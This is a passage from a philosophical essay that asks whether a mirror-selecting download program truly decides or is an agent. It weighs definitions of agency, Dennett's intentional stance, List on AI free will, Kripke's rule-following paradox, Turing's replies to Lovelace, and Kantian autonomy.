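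By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. For many systems that learn by trial and error during training and then stop learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but in general not the finished policy.

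Suppose mirror B slows down permanently. Version 3 learns from earlier downloads and switches to A, so it behaves like the mouse. Version 1 would keep using its own mirror, A, however slow A became, so it is no more an agent than the rock.

Version 2 is harder to classify. If its policy is "use whichever mirror measures fastest", it has only applied an old policy to new measurements, as a thermostat does when the room cools. If its policy is "use B", and measuring is part of how it arrives at that policy, then the policy has changed. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't settle this by itself, because they assume that whoever builds the model has already specified how to measure and alter both the variables and the rules that govern them. Still, unlike a thermostat, version 2 measures what each of its options would achieve.

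Suppose B stays fast but begins to deliver corrupted files. Version 1 doesn't use B, and if A's files were corrupted it would keep downloading them. Version 2 measures 20 MB per second from B, calculates a download time of 60 seconds and downloads the useless file. If mirror C began to send junk at 30 MB per second, version 2 would switch to C. Version 3 records that B is as fast as ever and returns to it the next day. None of them would change its behaviour because of the corruption, since nothing in their formulas represents whether a file is intact.

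The programmer would have to change them. She could make the program compare each file with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the original, and count only intact data towards a mirror's speed. A corrupted download from B would then have a measured speed of zero. With a step size of 0.2, version 3 would lower B's estimate from 20 to 16, then 12.8, then 10.2. That is below A's 12, so the fourth download would come from A. After this change, version 3 could deal with corruption at any mirror it uses without the programmer intervening again.

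Before the change, then, version 3 was an agent with respect to speed but not to getting a usable file. For that goal, the agent was the program together with the people who maintain it, if they heard about the problem. A person who downloaded files by hand would soon notice that the ones from B didn't open, and she could adapt on her own. But her ability to adapt is also limited, because she might not notice if B altered one digit in a large spreadsheet, and she might go on using B for years.

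The table applies each definition to the three versions as they were before the programmer added the check.

| Definition | Version 1: fixed list | Version 2: measures | Version 3: learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, agent | Yes, if any input counts as sensing | Yes | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig, rational agent | Yes, but only because it can't test the mirrors | Yes, given its measurements | Yes for each download, given its estimates |
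| Wooldridge and Jennings, four marks | Limited autonomy | Limited autonomy, reactivity | Limited autonomy, slow reactivity |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Yes, during a download | Yes, across downloads |
| Floridi and Sanders, at the user's level | Interactive only | Interactive and autonomous | Interactive and adaptable |
| Bergstra, decision taking | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, if speeds change | No | Depends on what counts as the policy | Yes |
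| Kenton and colleagues, if files are corrupted | No | No | No |

### Are these definitions too cheap?

One objection is that a definition that counts a thermostat as an agent is too broad to be interesting. A program can easily meet it, and meeting it doesn't show whether the program decides as a person does. Franklin and Graesser partly agree, as they think their class of agents is too large to be useful as it stands and expect people to add requirements for particular purposes.

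The usual reply is that engineers need a thin concept of an agent and don't intend it as a theory of the mind. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. Floridi and Sanders set aside mental states and free will so that they can discuss the good and harm software does without first settling whether it has a mind. The thin concept also helps programmers, who can use Kenton and colleagues' test to work out in advance which changes a program will handle and which will require a new version.

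This is a good defence of the definitions, but it makes them less useful for showing that the computer and the person differ only in degree. That argument began with the premise that deciding *is* selecting among options in the light of a goal. A definition that makes no claim about minds can only identify a feature that the program and the person share. It leaves open whether a person's decision involves something more, so it can't establish the premise.

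Some of these features seem to matter when we judge people. Suppose a man says he chooses the quickest way home every evening. The council closes one lane of his usual road for a year, which doubles his journey time. He knows this, but he keeps driving that way and gives no other reason for it. We would begin to doubt that he was choosing the quickest way. So sensitivity to what one's actions achieve is plausibly required for deciding on the best means to a goal, even if it isn't sufficient. Version 1 doesn't meet this requirement, but version 3 does, as long as the only thing that changes is the speed of the mirrors it uses.

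## Do we need beliefs and goals to explain the computer?

When version 3 switches from mirror B to mirror A, its user could say that the program wants a short download and has come to believe that A is faster. Its programmer could say that B's estimate has fallen below A's and that the program uses the mirror with the highest estimate. Both can predict that the next file will come from A, but only the user refers to a belief and a goal. If the programmer's explanation is always at least as good, there is little reason to think that the program has beliefs and goals, and without them it could hardly have reasons of its own.

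### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguishes three stances, or strategies for predicting what a system will do. He illustrates them with a chess-playing computer, but they also work for a computer that picks a download route.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from the laws of nature and the object's physical condition. Predicting version 2's choice of mirror this way would mean following electric charges through billions of transistors, which is possible in principle but not in practice. The physical stance is more useful when something breaks. If the network cable has been cut, anyone can predict that no file will arrive, without knowing anything about the program.

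From the design stance, one assumes that each part will do its job. The programmer knows version 2's formula, so when B slows down during the download, she can work out that A now has the shortest expected time and predict that the computer will switch to A. She doesn't need to know what the chips are made of, but her prediction may fail if one of them is faulty.

Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as having information and goals, and working out the most rational thing for it to do. A user who has never seen the formula can reason that version 2 wants the file soon and believes A is now the fastest mirror, so it will switch to A. The information can be false. Version 3 keeps going back to B after B has slowed down, and the user can explain this by saying that it still believes B is fast.

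Predictions from the intentional stance depend on the design being good, and they fail where it isn't. If the user thinks that version 2 wants a usable file, she will predict that it leaves B once B's files arrive corrupted, but it stays. She can still use the intentional stance if she attributes a narrower goal to the program, to receive as many bytes per second as possible whether or not they are usable, but that goal nearly restates the programmer's formula.

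Dennett considers the choice of stance a practical matter. Someone playing against a chess computer adopts the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance, and one person can switch between them without contradicting herself. He thinks doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs are misplaced, because calling it an intentional system means only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. On this view, the user and the programmer have nothing to disagree about. But the two arguments about the route-picker concern whether it shares a property with a human being, and being able to predict the computer and the human by the same method doesn't settle that.

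### Evidence that a system is an agent

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus, even if other people can only guess at it. On the second, it is more like whether they have talent or style, and the answer depends a good deal on the interests of whoever is asking.

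In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) adopts Dennett's method but moves it towards the first view. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to.

List proposes three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

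1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a state to bring about or rank several such states.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that the system could take.
3. Causal control: the system's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List thinks that a system that meets the first condition also meets the second, because explanations in terms of beliefs and desires normally assume that someone has several options, evaluates them in light of her goals and picks one accordingly. A political scientist who explains a man's vote this way assumes that he could have voted for another party. List argues separately that deterministic code doesn't remove these options, that a system can meet the conditions even if it acts only when prompted, and that it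 needn't be conscious.

A committee member's intention to vote yes causally controls her raising her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of her brain explains this less well, because many details of that state could have been different and she would still have raised her arm.

Version 2 seems to pass easily, which would mean that a very short program appears to have free will. Its measurements represent the speeds of the mirrors, and its choice rule sets a short download as the target. It has three mirrors to pick from. It wouldn't have started with B if B had measured slowest, and it would start with B on other evenings if B measured fastest.

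List considers this objection in the case of a chess computer that scores every legal move with an objective function and plays the best one. He replies that one can describe the same computer without mentioning choice. Each arrangement of the board is a state, and a fixed rule leads from each state to exactly one next state, the one that the best-scoring move produces. Likewise, one can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, or just describe its switch. List concludes that we should regard a system as a choosing agent only if this explains it clearly better than a description without agency. He thinks it doesn't for the chess computer or the thermostat, but often does for people. For example, nobody could explain an election by listing the states of the voters' neurons.

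### A table with a million rows

The route-picker is small enough for someone to write out its state-change rule in full without referring to a goal or an option. If each of the three mirrors has a whole-number speed from 1 to 100 MB per second, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations, and a table with one row for each could list the mirror that the program uses. The row for speeds of 12, 20 and 8 would contain B, and the row for 12, 5 and 8 would contain A. In 14,950 rows, two or three mirrors tie for fastest, so the table also needs an answer for ties, such as the tied mirror that comes first in the alphabet.

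A computer could use this table to pick a mirror. With the rows in a fixed order, it would have to store only the answers, about a quarter of a megabyte. But "take the fastest mirror", with a few words about ties, describes the same behaviour in one line. The same line also covers a speed of 12.5, which isn't in the table, and a fourth mirror, which would increase the table to 100 million rows. If the line is a description in terms of choice and the table is the only alternative, the route-picker passes List's test.

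List himself notes in a footnote that one might argue the choice hasn't really disappeared from the description if defining the state-change rule requires referring to the objective function. The problem is worse for chess, because nobody could write out a table of every position. His mechanical description of the chess computer is short only because it uses the objective function.

However, a rule can involve a minimum without implying a choice or a goal. Light from a lamp bends at the surface of a pond on its way to a coin at the bottom. Physicists can calculate its path by finding the one that takes the least time, but the light doesn't compare paths.

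An accurate account of Version 2 has to include the comparison it makes. But a programmer can describe the comparison, too, without mentioning a goal: the computer divides R by each of three stored numbers, finds the smallest result and connects to the address stored with it. Nobody thinks a teacher's spreadsheet wants low marks when it finds the lowest mark in a class, though it goes through similar steps.

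The one-line rule therefore seems to be a shorter mechanical rule rather than a reworded goal. Comparing the goal with the table made the goal look more useful than it is, because the table is an extremely long mechanical description and the goal has to improve on the shortest one. "It wants a short download and believes that B is fastest" predicts the same mirror as the programmer's formula in every row. The formula also predicts the behavior that surprised the user, which is that the program stays with B when the files are corrupted.

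### Comparing the two descriptions by calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by the output it gives for each input and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer who sees only a system's behaviour begins by considering the two equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

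P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, as a weighted average over the goals the observer considers. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, as a weighted average over the devices she considers.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent heads for one balloon by the quickest way, with some chance of a wrong step. Each candidate device picks its next move based only on what is in the square ahead and what its last move was. There are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) fixed rules of this kind, and the devices may also deviate from their rules at random. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did, so the probability that it was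 an agent was about 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured the device description by a factor of more than 200 million.

The result depends on which candidates the observer includes. The device description also won when the triangle followed the walls, but none of the four candidate goals was to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that we may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid them, but they think the temptation fades once we know the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

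The probability that the route-picker is an agent depends on which other explanations an observer considers, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose she sees ten downloads, each from whichever of three mirrors was fastest at the time, and initially thinks the program is equally likely to be an agent or a mere device. An agent that wants speed and never makes a mistake would behave this way with probability 1. If the only device she considers picks mirrors at random, it would behave this way with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, so the probability that the program is an agent rises to 0.99998. If the only device she considers is the programmer's formula, it would also behave this way with probability 1, so the probability that the program is an agent stays at 1/2.

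Orseau and colleagues discuss a general form of this problem. If a device can be any computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, some device descriptions will contain a general procedure for pursuing goals. Such a description can imitate any agent once the agent's goal is added, so it exceeds the length of the agent description by at most the length of that procedure. They suggest also counting computing time, which greatly weakens the effect. They call the result a subjective probability because it reflects the observer's background knowledge. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The two descriptions of the route-picker are also about equally simple.

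### Is it only "as if"?

The philosopher John Searle would not accept a calculation like this as a test of whether a computer has beliefs. He holds that however well talk of beliefs and goals predicts a computer's behavior, the computer only acts *as if* it had them, whereas people's mental states are intrinsic, meaning that people really have them. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Searle's example of water that tries to reach the bottom of a hill "by ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance". Nobody thinks the water is literally trying. Searle argues that anything can be treated as mental for some purpose, so unless we separate literal from metaphorical descriptions of mental states, everything will turn out to have a mind.

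Hauser replies that people already distinguish between more and less figurative descriptions. Saying that an operating system recognised a print command is less figurative than saying that it erased someone's files because it hates him. The computer acts very much as if it recognised the command and only a little as if it hated anyone. By this standard, the water acts only a little as if it had a goal. It settles in the first hollow it reaches, even if a channel a metre away leads down to the valley, so anyone who predicted its path from its supposed goal would be wrong. Version 2, by contrast, leaves B while B is still delivering data, because it has measured A as well.

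Hauser also argues that a computer's acts, like a person's, can be purposeful under one description and not under another. A man who turns on a light may alert a burglar without intending to. Hauser's printer is east of his computer, so the computer sends electric signals east when it starts the printer. He argues that its aim is only to start the printer, since it would still do so if he moved the printer west. Suppose, similarly, that mirror B is in Oslo. When version 2 uses B, it is using the fastest mirror and also using a mirror in Oslo, but it would switch to another mirror as soon as that one became faster.

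Hauser concludes that a computer's purposeful acts depend on what is inside it as much as a person's depend on what is inside them. He is right that something in the program, and not just in the observer, separates "fastest" from "in Oslo". But the programmer's formula also accounts for that, and Searle can say that a formula is all there is. Dennett denies that even people have underived intentionality. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. If Searle is right, the route-picker and the person differ in kind, but not because picking a download route is simple, since his objection would apply equally to a program that could hold a long conversation about which route to take.

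### What if the observer knew more?

Perhaps people ascribe beliefs and goals only to systems they don't understand well enough. We can predict a lectern from the intentional stance by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett excludes the lectern by requiring that the stance be *needed* for reliable and detailed predictions, and we can predict a lectern just as well from physics. But Dennett then imagines Martians who can predict human beings from physics alone. They don't need the intentional stance for us, so we seem to have beliefs only for observers with our own limitations.

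In *The intentional stance*, Dennett answers that the Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only from the intentional stance. Suppose a man wants his sister to know that he will be late. He might phone her, send a message or ask a colleague to call. These events have little in common physically, but anyone who knows what he wants can predict that she will probably find out somehow. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and he notes with amusement that some critics attacked him because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions and others because they are obviously real.

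The same worry arises with simple machines. In *Small Intentional Systems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy, writing as JMC (1979), compares a householder, who may know only what his thermostat does, with a heating engineer, who knows how it works. McCarthy would let both take the intentional stance. He thinks a theory would be very awkward if it allowed the householder to take that stance but forbade it once he had studied the design. He compares the simplest systems to 0 and 1. Nobody would invent numbers just to count an empty set, but the number system is easier to understand if it begins with 0.

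List can avoid the awkwardness in another way. On his view, studying the design changes the householder's evidence, not the thermostat. The householder had some reason to regard it as an agent and now has a better reason not to. However, List also allows that a system may count as a choosing agent if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible", and what is feasible depends on who is explaining. In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, whereas List treats a chess computer as an easy case for a mechanical explanation.

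Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a test that depends less on the observer. Under his "unity condition", we may ascribe wants and thoughts only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing suitable in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal gets food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. These episodes are united by the fact that the behaviour is likely to bring it food. An observer who could explain each episode chemically would still learn something from being told that the animal wants food, for example that it will go after that rabbit somehow.

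Bennett means his condition to exclude thermostats, and it excludes the route-picker too, because all million rows of the table share a mechanical feature. In each row, the program connects to the mirror with the smallest R / v(i).

The route-picker's goal is easy to replace with a mechanical rule partly because the programmer wrote it down in one place. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. If someone trained a similar network to pick mirrors, and it nearly always picked the fastest, an observer who compared only descriptions of the two systems' inner workings might call the network an agent and the route-picker a device, even though the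 network did the same job slightly less well.

Bennett's condition doesn't have this result, because a rule about speeds would also cover the network's selections, however obscure its inner workings. A stronger candidate would have to act in more varied ways. It might find half of the file in an old backup and fetch only the rest, get a copy from another computer in the house, or wait for a faster connection, all without following a programmer's list of these methods. The best description of what these actions have in common may then be that each is likely to get the user her file.

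## Is the computer merely following rules?

Agents can follow rules. A nurse who washes her hands before touching a patient is following one, and nobody doubts that she is an agent. The route-picker's programmer can explain everything it does with the short rule she wrote, and some people would conclude that it can't be deciding because it only follows that rule. They would have to say how the computer's way of following rules differs from the nurse's.

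### Fitting, running and grasping a rule

Behaviour can fit a rule that plays no part in producing it. Version 1 always uses mirror A, so on an evening when A is the fastest, its behaviour fits the rule "take the fastest mirror", although the program contains no such rule. Version 2 contains this rule as a formula, and the computer connects to B because the formula gives the shortest time for B.

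A person can also be guided by a rule because she takes it to be correct. Suppose the user downloads her files by hand and means to use the fastest mirror, but one evening she clicks on C by accident. She realises her mistake, cancels the download and clicks on B. Version 2 may also switch mirrors, but only because new measurements give a new result. It doesn't regard its earlier selection as wrong.

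The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called behaviour "pattern-governed" if it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to conform and weakened the tendency not to, in a 1974 definition that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*. Such behaviour involves neither a written formula nor a grasp of the rule, and nobody needs to intend the pattern. For example, a toddler may call only red things "red" because her parents smile when she gets it right. Obeying a rule requires more, because the person must do what the rule demands *because* the rule demands it. Sellars thought that mature speakers must be able to do this too.

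Version 3 looks a little like the toddler, because each slow download weakens its tendency to use B. But the programmer wrote a formula to produce this result, so the pattern comes from her intention. A network that learned to pick mirrors through rewards would match the toddler better. Neither Version 3 nor the network would be obeying a rule in Sellars's sense.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) drew a related distinction. A "rule of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, is one a person can act on and be conscious of. A "law of behaviour" is a law of nature applied to a body, for example that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Turing used the distinction against the argument that people would be no better than machines if everyone lived by a complete set of rules of conduct, but no such set exists, so people aren't machines. Turing agrees that no set of rules covers every case.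 A rule about red and green lights, for instance, may not cover what a driver should do if both come on together. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people could be machines without living by a complete set of rules of conduct.

The argument would be valid if it were about laws of behaviour, because something is a machine of some sort if and only if such laws fully govern it. However, nobody has shown that human beings lack such laws, and failing to find them proves little. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

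The route-picker's formula can be a rule of conduct or a law of behaviour. It is a rule of conduct for the programmer if she works through it with a pencil and clicks on the mirror with the smallest T(i). In the computer it works as a law of behaviour, because the computer will connect to that mirror as long as the hardware is sound. A more precise charge is that the computer has laws of behaviour but no rules of conduct, while people have both.

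### Adding or "quadding"

This version of the charge assumes that people grasp rules, but it is hard to say what grasping a rule involves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be interpreted to fit the rule. Saul Kripke turned this into an arithmetical example in 1982.

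Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have said 5, because until now she has used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both operations. For example, 12 and 10 make 22 under either one. The sceptic doesn't question her memory or her arithmetic, and he admits that his suggestion is wild. But he says that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. That fact must also show why she *ought* to answer 125, not just why she will.

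Even if she had once told herself, "By 'plus' I mean plus, not quus", the sceptic could ask what she meant by those words. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some limit they have never passed, and the sceptic can put the change there.

Kripke applied the same reasoning to machines in a long footnote and in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains the argument from a transcript. If a machine answers 68 + 57 with 5, saying that it has malfunctioned assumes that it is an adding machine. If it is a quadding machine, 5 is the right answer and 125 would be a malfunction. We can't settle the matter by saying that the machine would answer 125 if it were working properly, because what counts as working properly is what is in doubt.

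Burgess concludes that a machine malfunctions only *as an implementation of a certain program*, so malfunctioning is not a physical property that the machine has on its own. Once someone specifies the program, the physical facts can arguably settle whether the machine is running it correctly, but they don't determine which program that is. We rarely notice this because our computers have designers with definite intentions. We couldn't appeal to such intentions for a machine that "just fell from the sky".

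Several readers commenting on *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012), a philosopher's defense of Kripke's argument, object that an engineer could settle the question by looking inside the machine. An engineer may indeed be able to predict what the machine will do with numbers it has never received. But another reader replies that his pocket calculator shows "Error" when a sum gets too large. Inspecting the circuits may explain the message, but it doesn't tell us whether the calculator is failing to add or correctly performing an operation that is like addition up to a limit. He points out that even a burnt-out part doesn't prove a malfunction, because a fuse is designed to burn out.

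Stabler (1987) disputes Kripke's conclusion in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that we can keep the usual explanation of what makes a machine compute one function rather than another and still answer Kripke without circular reasoning.

### A bug or a rule?

Suppose version 2 has worked well at home for two years. The user then takes her laptop to a university with a very fast network, where mirror A delivers 1,200 MB per second, B delivers 400 and C delivers 90. The program picks C, so her 1,200 MB file takes 13 seconds to download instead of one. She experiments and finds that the program picks the slowest mirror whenever any mirror's speed exceeds 1,000 MB per second, and the fastest otherwise.

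We can't tell from the computer's choices at home which rule it was following there. Every row of the table in the previous section, which has a million combinations of speeds up to 100 MB per second, fits both "take the fastest mirror" and "take the fastest mirror unless a speed exceeds 1,000 MB per second, and then take the slowest".

The programmer opens the code and finds a line that contains the exception. She can now predict what the program will do on any network, but she still needs to know why the line is there, because the same code and behaviour could be correct or a bug. Perhaps the owners of the mirrors had asked her to keep users with very fast connections away from the busiest servers, and she crudely solved this by sending them to the slowest mirror. Then the program worked correctly at the university, and a copy that picked A would have had a bug. Or perhaps she added the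 line during a test and forgot to delete it, in which case picking C was the bug.

Alternatively, the code may contain no exception, and a faulty chip may garble any number above 1,000. Turing calls this an "error of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave "otherwise than it was designed to do". A forgotten line of code is not an error of functioning, because every part of the machine works. Turing contrasts errors of functioning with "errors of conclusion", which are possible only if someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. The program makes an error of conclusion, whatever the cause, if it displays "C is the fastest mirror" when another mirror is faster, but not if it connects to C without a message, since it has then stated nothing false. As Kripke points out, though, even an error of functioning depends on what somebody designed the machine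 to do.

The programmer is the natural candidate to settle whether the exception is a bug, but a company may have commissioned the program and specified something else in writing. A network manager might also discover the exception, like it, and install the program on every laptop at the university for that reason. He would consider a "repaired" copy defective. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and what competence that user needs, but leaves both questions open.

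All these candidates are people. As Feser remarks, asking the programmer only confirms that nothing in the machine settles what it is supposed to do. If he is right, the first premise of the argument for a deep difference could be stronger. The programmer gave the computer its rule, and the computer can get that rule wrong only because of her or someone like her.

It is less clear that people are different. We can ask the woman in Kripke's example what she meant, but her answer uses words, and the sceptic's question applies to those too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is that we may say she means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. On this view, what she means also depends partly on other people, but she is one of the people who judge. She can check our sums, tell us that we forgot to carry a digit, or accept that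 she forgot to. The route-picker takes no part in the discussion about whether C was the right mirror. A chatbot could take some part, so this difference separates people less sharply from chatbots than from the route-picker.

Feser goes further. Following Aristotle and Aquinas, he holds that grasping abstract concepts is not a material process at all, and he takes Kripke's argument to show that no program running in the brain could explain the mind. If he is right, people differ in kind from every computer, however sophisticated.

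### Doing only what it is told

Ada Lovelace made a simpler complaint about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed. In a memoir of the 1840s, she denied that it could originate anything and wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing replies that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could do more, but that this doesn't show such a machine to be impossible. He adds that machines often surprise him, usually because he has predicted their behavior hastily and made a mistake. He thinks people who deny that machines can surprise anyone assume that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The programmer wrote version 3's rules, but she may be unable to say which mirror a copy will use after a month.

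Turing's observation that machines surprise him is a good reply to the claim that programmers always know what their programs will do, but a weaker one to the claim that programs originate nothing. He expects a critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind, and he answers that being surprised requires such an act whether the cause is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". But a book can surprise its reader without deciding anything, so a machine's ability to surprise us doesn't show that it decides.

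Turing imagines a learning machine that stores instructions among its beliefs and acts on them once it classes them as well established. One of his examples resembles the route-picker's rule: if one method has proved quicker than another, "do not use the slower method". The machine could get this instruction from a teacher or by generalising from experience. In the second case, nobody told it to avoid slow methods, although someone did build it to generalise.

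Turing considers the objection that a machine's rules can't change because they describe how it will react to anything that may happen to it. He agrees that those rules stay fixed, but says that learning changes only more limited rules, which hold for a time. Version 3 doesn't change even these. It adjusts its estimates of the mirrors but can't replace the instruction "take the highest estimate" with another.

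Lovelace's complaint may also apply to people. Turing asks how anyone can be sure that their own original work didn't grow from what their teachers taught them. If originating something means producing it without such help, perhaps nobody originates anything.

### Could it have taken another mirror?

Another objection is that a programmed system can't do otherwise. When the routes run at 12, 20 and 8 MB per second, version 2 takes B, and it would take B again under exactly the same conditions. If choosing requires more than one possible outcome, it seems the program never chooses.

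Adding chance wouldn't bring the program any closer to making a decision. The programmer could connect version 2 to a device that produces truly random numbers and let it pick a mirror at random one time in ten. The program's state would then no longer determine what it does, and its downloads would be slower on average.

Human behaviour may be deterministic too. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism. Some compatibilists deny that a free choice needs alternatives. Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when the Church asked him to renounce his criticism. Dennett still regards Luther's refusal as a free choice. List thinks Luther did have an alternative. He could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his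 values, and he wasn't prepared to do that.

List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. If determinism is true, a complete description of a woman's brain and surroundings leaves only one thing she can do next. But a psychological description, such as that she is thirsty and reading a menu, fits many states of her brain. Some of those states may lead her to order water and others juice. Both are possible relative to the psychological description, and List thinks this is the sort of possibility that matters for choice. It doesn't require her to be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else, but he still regards the choice as his.

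To see how this might apply to the route-picker, suppose the screen rounds the mirrors' speeds to whole numbers and shows 12 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C. If the stored speeds of A and B are 12.3 and 11.8, the program takes A. If they are 11.9 and 12.4, it takes B. Both outcomes are possible relative to what the screen shows, but only one is possible relative to the stored speeds. Rounding the display does not give the program a choice.

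List can reply that a rough description counts only if it best explains the system and describes it as an agent with options. This rules out the rounded display, but it also means that the argument can't show that the route-picker has options, because the programmer's formula explains what the program does at least as well as a description that includes options. List's argument therefore shows that determinism doesn't disqualify the route-picker, but it doesn't show that the program has alternatives unless there is already a good case for treating it as an agent.

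### People as mechanisms

Defenders of the computer can also reply that people are mechanisms. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue that simple organisms such as bacteria are "rule-following" systems, like programs, and that complex human behaviour also emerges from rule-following mechanisms. If people still have a point of view from which things matter to them, nothing in principle prevents a program from having one. Dennett similarly says, in a passage List quotes, that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

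If human thought is mechanical, then people are mechanisms that are also agents, which is a good argument against the claim that no mechanism can be an agent. Someone who agrees with Feser will deny that human thought is mechanical. The argument doesn't show that every mechanism is an agent, since a cuckoo clock is a mechanism but not an agent.

The reply also uses "rule-following" in an unusually broad sense. Botelho and colleagues call a system rule-following if its state and the forces acting on it, including gravity and electrical forces, completely determine its behaviour. A falling apple would therefore count as following rules. Rules of this kind are what Turing called laws of behaviour, and a critic of the route-picker can accept that they govern the brain. The critic's complaint was that the program doesn't act on rules of conduct, as people also do. Pointing out that brains and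 computers both obey laws of behaviour doesn't answer that complaint.

Botelho and colleagues don't think every program has a point of view. On their account, an event matters to a system only if the system recognises how the event bears on its own goals, given what it can do and what its surroundings allow. They built a program that starts with no representation of its goals and observes itself as it acts. From these observations, it infers the apparent goals of its behaviour, what each action requires and changes, and which steps must come before others. It can then represent an action as important because it made a later one possible. They call this understanding "cold" because it consists of information without feeling, and they leave feelings for future research.

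The route-picker lacks even this cold understanding. When B slows down, T(i) for B rises, but nothing in the program represents a short download as its goal or the slowdown as a setback. To meet the condition, it would have to review its past downloads, notice that it nearly always used the fastest mirror, conclude that it seems to be aiming for speed, and recognise that B's slowdown makes this aim harder to achieve.

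## Does it matter where the goal came from?

A program that worked out from its past downloads that it was aiming for speed would know its goal, but the goal would still have come from its programmer. This is the important point for many philosophers because, according to *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, their analyses of autonomy focus on choosing one's own goals.

### Giving oneself the law

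Kant introduced the concepts of autonomy and its opposite, heteronomy, into philosophy. Heteronomy means taking one's law from outside. *Between heteronomy and autonomy. The presage of intention* describes autonomy in Kant's sense as the will's "being law to itself". Suppose a shopkeeper gives correct change because cheating would drive customers away. Her rule depends on something else she wants, so she might drop it with a tourist who will never return. On Kant's view, she would be autonomous if she gave correct change because it is right, on a principle she could want everyone to follow.

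In 2012, the philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo applied this idea to robots. She argued that a robot has only operational autonomy, because it doesn't make its own law. Having several possible responses doesn't make it free if a rule it didn't choose determines which one it gives. Her example, a "choice" that maximises some type of data, closely resembles what the route-picker does.

Ruffo considers the objection that nature and upbringing also determine what people do. She replies that people can partly escape these influences, since they fly in planes despite having no wings, and the existence of prisons shows that they break laws. Neither example is convincing. Flying in a plane breaks no law of physics. Burglars break what Turing calls rules of conduct, but they don't break laws of behaviour, and the route-picker's formula is a law of behaviour.

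Her comparison with slavery is better. A slave in antiquity had to obey his master's law, but he could still refuse and risk punishment, and Spartacus led a rebellion. The route-picker can't examine its instructions or refuse them. Ruffo adds that a robot that could disobey would be immoral and we would have to get rid of it, and that if a free robot obeyed anyway, we couldn't tell it was free. But disobedience isn't always wrong. A program that refused to fetch a stolen customer database would be better than one that obeyed. And a clerk who has never disobeyed an order may still have been free to do so, whether or not anyone could tell.

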